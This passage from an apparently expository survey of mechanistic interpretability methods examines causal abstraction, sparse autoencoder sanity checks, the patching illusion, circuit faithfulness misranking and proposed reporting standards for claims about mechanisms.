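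The restriction makes sense only if networks store information linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, store information non-linearly. They also cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Linear maps can still handle the circle because it lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane and swap everything in it. They have trouble when two variables share the same directions and no rotation can separate them.

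One way to test the assumption might be to compare maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own ability improved, whereas the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the conclusion that the model represents the variable linearly, though they find it tempting. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the answer.

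Requiring linear maps does not make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues swapped the activations of whole neurons, which is more restrictive than swapping arbitrary directions, so each of their 159 mappings would still be available if all rotations were allowed. Linear maps rule out the extreme case in which every algorithm fits, but several algorithms may still fit, and one algorithm may fit in several places.

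### Adding axioms for the intermediate steps

A test can also require more than correct outputs after a swap. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy doesn't directly measure whether the network's intermediate values match those of the explanation. They base their approach on abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by running them on simplified values, such as "positive" or "negative" instead of an exact number.

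They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the explanation's values, and another, γ, translates those values back into activations. There are four main axioms, each of which has to hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error one is willing to accept:

1. If the network and the explanation both run from the start to step i, the translated activations equal the explanation's values.
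2. If the explanation performs only step i, starting from the network's translated activations, its result equals the network's translated activations after that step.
3. If the explanation replaces all the steps up to i and the network finishes the calculation, the output stays the same.
4. If the explanation replaces only step i, the output stays the same.

The second and fourth axioms test the steps separately, and the first and third test how they work in sequence. Both kinds of test are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation fails on half of all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition contains evidence similar to what the second and fourth axioms require, but not the first and third.

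They applied the axioms to that analysis and to a new one, of a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The transformer is right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the formula clause by clause and that the second tests different assignments of true and false to the variables. They report that both explanations satisfy the axioms. Checking this takes little computation, since it only requires counting failures on a sample of inputs.

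The axioms rule out explanations that get the output right by the wrong steps, as long as the translations are simple. With unrestricted translations, the lookup trick works again. Suppose the input can be recovered from the activations at every step before the output. For the addition network, α can look up the input and return the values our preferred algorithm would have on it, such as S = 9 and c = 3. To translate back, γ can return the network's activations on an input that gives those values, such as (4, 5, 3), and the network then outputs 12. All four axioms hold without error, and they hold equally well for the algorithm that computes b + c first.

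Palumbo and colleagues say that their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient, and this example supports that. Adding axioms can rule out some explanations, but the axioms, like causal abstraction, need a limit on the translations, and they do not include one.

### Treating several explanations as one

Some of the surviving explanations may be the same explanation in different forms, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. Partly in response to Méloux and colleagues, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a rule for identifying such cases in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

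Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence without writing the explanations down. They take two models and make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how the model does the task. They then measure how well a linear function can predict one variant's activations from another's. Let p₁ be the share of comparisons in which a variant of the first model is at least as close to another variant of that model as to a variant of the second, and define p₂ the same way for the second model. The score, which they call congruity, is

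congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both models use the same mechanism, either variant should be equally likely to be the closer one. Both shares are then 0.5 and the congruity is 1. If variants are always closer to other variants of the same model, both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers with a known mechanism. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

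On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier researchers found that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit and that two sizes of GPT-2 share another. If such results hold up, someone could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

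They also prove a bound that makes clear when similar activations are good evidence. If D is the distance between two explanations, measured by how far apart their implementations are, then

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + further error terms,

where d is the difference between the two models' activations and κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each explanation vary among themselves. A vague explanation has very different implementations, so its κ is large, and the bound allows D to be large even when the activations look alike. In the extreme case of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, where any map is allowed, the notion of an implementation becomes so broad that it no longer separates explanations. Sun and Toneva therefore also have to restrict the maps.

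With this approach, a researcher would look for one class of equivalent explanations instead of one explanation, which seems a sensible aim. But it doesn't put all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found into one class. Two explanations that fit the same network share at least one implementation, whereas equivalent explanations must share all of them. The interpretations "not p" and "q and not p" would count as different, because one could build a network that outputs 1 when p and q are both 0, and it would implement only the first. The estimate also starts from a circuit, since someone has to know which components are safe to alter. If several circuits pass the usual tests, the choice of circuit could affect the result.

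### Asking only for prediction and control

Researchers can also stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people change it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different basic quantities but predict the same results. If two explanations of a network agreed on every input and every intervention, it would matter little which one researchers used.

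Most of the rival explanations in these studies are interchangeable for some purposes but not others. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the XOR network can use either "not p" or "q and not p", but someone who plans to edit the network has to choose between them. When p is 0 and q is 1, switching q off should change the answer under the second interpretation but not under the first. The pragmatic view allows more than one explanation in principle, but a demanding standard of prediction can still eliminate many rivals. Such a standard would have eliminated the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names, because those maps failed on another set.

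The view is hardest to accept for situations people haven't been able to test, which is where they most want an explanation. Two explanations may have predicted everything correctly so far and still disagree about what the network will do in those situations. A researcher who has found only one of them can't know that the other predicts something different, so it's worth searching for rival explanations even if the first one works.

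## Can observation tell a mechanism from an artefact?

A pattern found in a trained network is an artefact if it comes from the method or the data and would appear even if the network had learned nothing. Researchers who choose between rival explanations usually assume that the patterns they are explaining are not artefacts. They can check for artefacts by repeating an analysis without the thing the finding is supposed to depend on. If they credit a finding to training, for example, they can see whether it also appears in an untrained network.

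### Networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders need this test because researchers often judge them by whether their features have clear descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They made one version by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers matching its mean and variance, and another by randomising everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. A third used the weights from before training.

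They scored the features automatically. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of it. It is then given texts with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. For Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, and earlier researchers had also found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

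Heap and colleagues then took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The scores dropped to nearly 0.5, which suggests that random networks score highly because each token always has the same embedding. A random network starts from the same vector whenever the word "trainers" occurs, so the word produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and a description that names the word will be right almost every time. Changing the vector at each occurrence removes the pattern.

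Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while in the random ones it was usually smaller and did not increase. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their description. The average description score doesn't reveal this difference.

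### Random parts in the autoencoder

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it then adds to the reconstruction. They froze one or the other at random values. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move, but only as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, and the headline results were close:

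| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Autoencoder with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer about the language spoken there as French. The third test is easy to pass by luck, because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 features.

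The softer constraint leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A decoder direction can therefore satisfy the constraint and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. With the decoder completely frozen, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that frozen decoders were also markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the circuit for indirect object identification. Some intervention tests can thus detect learned directions even where description scores can't.

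Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation. But three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

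A random dictionary is an easy way to test whether a result depends on learned features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, changes a model's features far more than a new random seed does. The change was 15.9 standard deviations from the seed-to-seed average with a trained dictionary and 16.4 with a random one, so it is real but not specific to learned features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which uses features to match related entries such as biomedical terms, learned features did better than random ones. The researchers had decided in advance how large a lead would count. On three biomedical tasks, the learned features led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where a correct first guess scores 1 and a correct second guess scores 0.5.

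### Features that depend on size and seed

Even if a dictionary outperforms a random one, its features are not necessarily the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

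The duplicates often combined several features rather than simply refining an old one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can list these six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can list all nine combinations and use only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a researcher finds an Einstein feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

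The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. The pair trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features, and the pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, around 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had excellent descriptions, so one run can miss features that researchers would have reported as findings from another.

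Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

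An unstable feature is not necessarily an artefact. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and something similar seems to happen with autoencoders. The unstable features from one run spanned much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs recovered roughly the same plane. In such a case a researcher can make claims about the plane but should not attach much meaning to any one axis.

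The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2. Removing them did much less damage to its predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. (The team removed more of them because they are active less often.)

Reappearance also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though the features could still get high description scores. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) found that a measure of how evenly a dictionary's directions cover the activation space also distinguishes the two, though it compared only one trained model with a random copy. In all ten layers compared, the directions were less even for the trained model than for the random copy, where the measure stayed within 0.7% of its floor.

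Two features can also point in nearly the same direction without doing the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares how the output changes when a feature is removed with how it changes when the matching feature from an autoencoder trained with another seed is removed. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

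### Patching that wakes a dormant path

Interventions are supposed to show what a network uses, which descriptions alone can't do. But patching produces combinations of activations that may never occur in an ordinary run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can succeed for this reason alone. This can happen even in a layer with two neurons.

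Suppose a network has learned to output its input x, and a main route carries x straight to the output. Beside this route are two neurons, u and v. The first always equals x, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is always 0, but the network would add 2v to the output if v ever changed. The output is

x + 2v = x.

Neither neuron does anything in an ordinary run. We now take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so that (u, v) is (1, 0) in the base run and (5, 0) in the source run, and patch from the source into the base:

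| What we patch | New (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | (5, 0) | 1 |
| v alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| the diagonal direction only | (3, 2) | 5 |

In the last row we swap only the component of the activations along r = (1, 1)/√2, as distributed alignment search does. The source differs from the base by (4, 0), and the component of this difference along r is (2, 2). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (3, 2), and the output becomes 1 + 2·2 = 5. The network also outputs 5 for the source input, and the same swap gives the source's output for every pair of inputs.

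A search for the best direction would therefore give the diagonal a perfect score, which might mislead a researcher into concluding that this layer carries x to the output. The information about x lies along u, but only v affects the output, and nothing except the patch connects them. Large layers have many directions that later layers ignore and many that hardly vary, so a search has many such pairs to combine. Makelov and colleagues reported real cases in indirect object identification and factual recall.

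The table also suggests comparing the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole layer. Here, patching the direction changes the output completely, but patching both neurons has no effect. When a part has a larger effect than the whole, the effect may come from a dormant path. This check isn't conclusive, because a genuine effect can also disappear when the whole layer is patched, if another part of the layer cancels it.

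In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the definition of an illusion. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply does not change the arithmetic of the example, in which a direction gets a perfect score but plays no role in ordinary runs. It does make such cases harder to recognise from a direction's geometry alone. Whether a path counts as dormant also depends on which inputs and conditions researchers have tried. The backup heads of GPT-2 small, for example, are dormant until other heads are ablated, yet a patch that activated them would have revealed something worth knowing.

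### A higher score for a worse circuit

Faithfulness tests of whole circuits also create unusual conditions, because researchers replace everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether this replacement can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one. They used pretrained language models on four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification, and ten small networks with known mechanisms.

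To keep search algorithms out of the comparison, they edited the reference circuits. They removed some connections or heads at random and added the same number from outside, so all the circuits for a task were the same size. The edits replaced anything from a single component to 75% of the circuit. Each circuit was scored for faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on how close its probabilities came to the full network's. On 100 other prompts, the team counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network (or, in one task, a correct answer). They call it misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second test.

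For the score, they replaced the signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, with averages, or with zeros. The second test always used activations from other prompts. For pairs of edited circuits in the four pretrained-model tasks, their counts work out as follows:

| Replacement used for the score | Pairs misranked | Median loss from choosing the wrong circuit | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
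|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 5.7% | 1.0 point | 0.7% |
| Averages | 15.5% | 3.0 points | 5.9% |
| Zeros | 32.1% | 14.1 points | 21.0% |

On one task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year, scoring with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Misranking was also common among circuits found by four automated search methods. Even with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was at most 2 points.

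The results for zeros and averages are a good reason not to choose circuits by those scores alone. The results in the first row are less worrying. The test ran each circuit 300 times, on 100 prompts with three sets of replacements each. A loss of 1 point is therefore a difference of three answers, and some of the reversals are probably noise. The second test also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it favours scores that use the same replacement and is not a neutral measure of what the circuit does inside the intact network. This may explain part of the difference between the rows.

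Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered surroundings. They tested this on 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts, restoring some of the intact network's signals around both circuits and computing the score again. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The surroundings clearly influence the ranking. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the figure of 96 is hard to judge without knowing how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

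### Null hypotheses

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity in its brain because it tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. If one tests 10,000 inactive places at the usual 5% level, about 500 will appear active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers run a similar risk, since several of their methods give plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative.

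To test whether a result reflects a mechanism or an artefact, a researcher first decides what the result would look like if the claim were false. If the claim is that training produced a circuit, the researcher can run the same search on 19 networks with random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of scoring higher than all 19. The researcher has to repeat the whole procedure on each random network, including any choice of the best layer or feature, because otherwise the trained network has had more chances to score well.

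Such a test catches the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found, provided trained and random networks can differ on the score used. However, it rules out only the alternative that the researcher has stated. Training could have produced the neurons u and v, so a comparison with random networks might not expose the patching illusion. For a claim about a direction, a better alternative might be the best direction that the same search finds in a layer known to play no part in the task. For a claim about a circuit, it might be other circuits of the same size.

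### Confidence intervals for interventions

Researchers usually report a patching result as a single number, from however many prompts they happened to run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a margin of error. One first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and scores each trial between 0 and 1. For n independent trials, the average score is then within

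√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. Many people check the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee therefore also gives margins that hold simultaneously for every number of trials. With the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points instead of 4.3. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in his experiments.

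Researchers also tend to concentrate trials on cases where an explanation seems to fail, which makes a plain average misleading. Suppose an explanation fails on 1% of interventions. If half the trials are drawn from the full range of interventions and half only from the failures, about 50.5% of trials will fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each trial by its probability under sampling from the full range, divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. Failures get a weight of about 0.02 and successes a weight of 2, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%.

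He applied the method to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and to simplified versions of an image classifier. It confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support. The results also depended on which interventions the claim covered. For instance, swapping each variable with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than doing so with a probability of 50%, and an explanation can pass one and fail the other.

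These intervals would show which of the smallest reversals that Geng and colleagues counted are supported by the data, but they would not help with the large ones. When activations outside a circuit are set to zero, the interval for its score could be narrow and valid, and the wrong circuit could still score higher. They would also not help with the diagonal direction in the patching example, which scores 100% however many pairs one tries.

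### Does the signal of structure survive?

Olah and Jermyn argued that a sufficiently detailed pattern must reflect something in the object. The features of random networks do have real structure, since their descriptions correctly predict which words activate them, but much of that structure comes from the text. For features that researchers have only described from examples, the argument therefore doesn't show that the network learned the structure.

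The argument is more convincing when the pattern is in the weights, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because the weights don't change with the input. A random network would still be a useful control. A neuron's weights help determine which angle it prefers, so sorting a random network's neurons by preferred angle would probably also produce a faint pattern in the weights. The pattern in the trained network should be far stronger and more regular.

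The best evidence that a feature in a language model isn't an artefact comes from tests that random networks fail. A feature is unlikely to be an artefact of the text or of one training run if it reappears across seeds, responds to many different words with the same meaning, and changes the output as predicted when someone edits it. The Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the last condition, but its features came from a single trained dictionary, so we don't know whether a dictionary trained with another seed would have divided the computation into the same parts.

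## What must a paper show to support a claim about mechanism?

Critics have found many faults in interpretability papers only after publication. For example, Wang and colleagues described their circuit for indirect object identification in 2022, and Makelov and colleagues described the patching illusion a year later. Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules for what authors should state, test or report before others accept a claim about a mechanism, whether or not the finding is useful.

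### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argue that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network should state the assumptions under which the evidence supports it. They borrow this rule from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics.

Suppose an economist finds that people who took a training course earn more than people who did not. The course may have raised their pay, or more ambitious people may have signed up for it. To estimate the course's effect from this difference, the economist might assume unconfoundedness, which here means that among people of the same age, schooling and past earnings, chance determined who took the course. The economist also has to assume that one person's training does not affect another's pay, which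 would be false if graduates of the course took jobs from everyone else. Under these assumptions, comparing similar people who did and did not take the course gives its effect, and readers who doubt the result know which assumptions to question. Economists expect one another to state such assumptions.

Lin and Liu ask five things of an interpretability paper:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
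2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors offer a test, an analysis of what changes if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Researchers who use activation patching assume that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and that the score measures the behaviour in question. Those who attribute behaviour to features from a sparse autoencoder assume that the dictionary has recovered the network's own features and that these do not split into simpler ones. Those who use causal abstraction assume that the match found by their search is real and not an accident of optimisation.

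Lin and Liu think researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness or a large ablation effect, when they should defend these assumptions. They summarize the point as "Validation is not identification," and the patching illusion is an example.

The parallel with economics is imperfect. Economists need to assume unconfoundedness because they usually can't decide who takes the course, whereas interpretability researchers set the activations themselves and can measure a patch's effect on the output without that assumption. They still need assumptions to conclude from this effect that a component does a particular job when nobody is intervening. Most of the assumptions Lin and Liu list concern this second step, so the rule still makes sense.

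### What the audits counted

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, which they chose by hand to cover several methods. One coder searched the main text of each. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part; the other four stated none. The coder found no falsification tests, but three papers had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and two kept them separate. Those last two were mainly about how validation can fail. Lin and Liu do not claim that the ten papers represent the field.

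For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They agreed to different degrees on the four questions:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

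Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. On disclosure, chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so kappa is (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.26.

Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Nineteen papers gave a validation score instead of stating their assumptions if the coders' disagreements were settled in the paper's favour, and 26 did if they were settled against it. The lower count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on patching illusions has made researchers who use patching more careful.

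They present "0 of 30" as their most robust finding, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. A section on assumptions would be in the main text, so the coders would almost certainly have missed it. The count therefore shows little more than that no abstract mentioned one. Two further checks by other coders also relied on abstracts. The 0 of 10 result is better evidence because the coder searched whole papers, although it depends on one person's reading of a small, hand-picked sample.

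Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly. It may also mean that an abstract contains too little information to answer the question.

### From an effect to a mechanism

An author can disclose every assumption and still run the wrong experiments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues use the history of neuroscience to separate several steps that are easy to confuse. They start from the premise that every finding depends partly on how one measures, then give five principles:

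1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Distinguish the roles of the components from the way they are organised.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the unit of explanation.

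An experiment on zebra finches illustrates the third principle. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but when researchers permanently destroy the same region, the song recovers after a while. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate disruption is weak evidence that the region itself is needed for singing. Backup heads cause a similar problem in language models, and how much they compensate varies from input to input.

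Hu and colleagues say that to establish a component's role, researchers should state what operation it performs and derive predictions that do not also follow from rival accounts. The predictions should cover where an intervention's effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay roughly the same.

Working out how a mechanism's parts are organised usually takes more than one intervention. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts that movement. Each side might maintain this activity independently, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. It seems that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other, which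 silencing one side alone would not have established.

Hu and colleagues do not expect every study to address all five principles or follow them in order. The principles are therefore more useful for judging how strong a claim an experiment supports than for deciding whether to accept a paper.

### Choosing between explanations

If several explanations survive the experiments, researchers need some reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have collected "explanatory virtues", properties they believe make an explanation more likely to be true, from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, but others need a definition.

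Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation E predicts several observations together than it predicts them one by one:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)].

Suppose we ablate a head and the network fails at two tasks. Under one explanation, the tasks are unrelated and each has a 50% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 25%. Under a second explanation, the tasks depend on the same mechanism and fail together or not at all. Each still has a 50% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is also 50%. The co-explanation of the second explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, while that of the first is 0.

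An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation. Suppose adding an exception makes an explanation 5 bits more complex. If the exception raises the log probability of the data by 3 bits, the score falls and the original is better. If it raises it by 8 bits, the score improves, so the original was not hard to vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to whether an explanation is simple, hard to vary, and fruitful (successful at predicting new data). Counting an explanation's virtues would not be enough, because a complete record of every calculation in a network is accurate, causal and checkable, but as complicated as the network itself.

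They also rate how well existing methods take the virtues into account. Clustering activations is simple and testable but does not trace any causal steps. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and simplicity, but researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification, so the explanations may be easy to vary. Circuits trace causal steps and make falsifiable predictions, but researchers tend to study each circuit in isolation, and no general laws say which circuits a network should contain. Compact proofs, which Jaburi has also worked on, do best overall because the method directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

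The formulas make these ratings look more exact than they are. Applying the formulas requires the probability of the data under an explanation, which can rarely be derived from a circuit diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rate the methods by judgement, using a written rubric.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three criteria for a claim about mechanism. The claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different kinds of input. And it should predict what the model will do in new conditions.

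They explain why prediction matters with an example from translation. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model chooses a masculine word in Spanish, and in the researchers' examples all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Repeating the experiment on similar sentences would not rule out either interpretation. But the two make different predictions for a sentence about a male nurse, so testing one could decide between them.

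Lee and colleagues apply the criteria to four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as particular signs of disease in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. None of the four meets all three criteria. Lee and colleagues argue in some detail for their verdict on sparse autoencoders. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests, found using chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They say little about why probing counts as reproducible.

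A single verdict for a whole family is also rather coarse, because falsifiability is a property of individual claims. The same method may produce both the vague claim "this feature represents Texas" and the claim "replacing this feature with the one for California will change the answer to Sacramento", which can clearly fail.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

A paper that meets every standard when it appears may still turn out to be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for review to continue after publication. Its main example is the dispute over networks that combine permutations, where both conflicting papers had passed peer review.

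They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and objections that are too small for a paper of their own. People could comment on a single plot or claim. They could also propose guidelines, debate them with evidence, and revise them at any time. The platform would record which claims depend on which others and, if someone refuted an assumption, warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. Biologists set a precedent for such shared guidelines in 2001, when they published a list of the minimum information that others need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

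Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit to show what a guideline might catch. A hospital uses a model to label descriptions of patients as urgent or not urgent, and a paper claims to have found the components responsible, on the evidence that patching them makes the label "urgent" more probable. The auditors compare the logits of the two labels and find that patching some of these components barely changes the difference between them. For example, if a patch changes the probabilities of "urgent", "not urgent" and everything else from 20%, 20% and 60% to 40%, 40% and 20%, "urgent" becomes twice as probable, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "not urgent".

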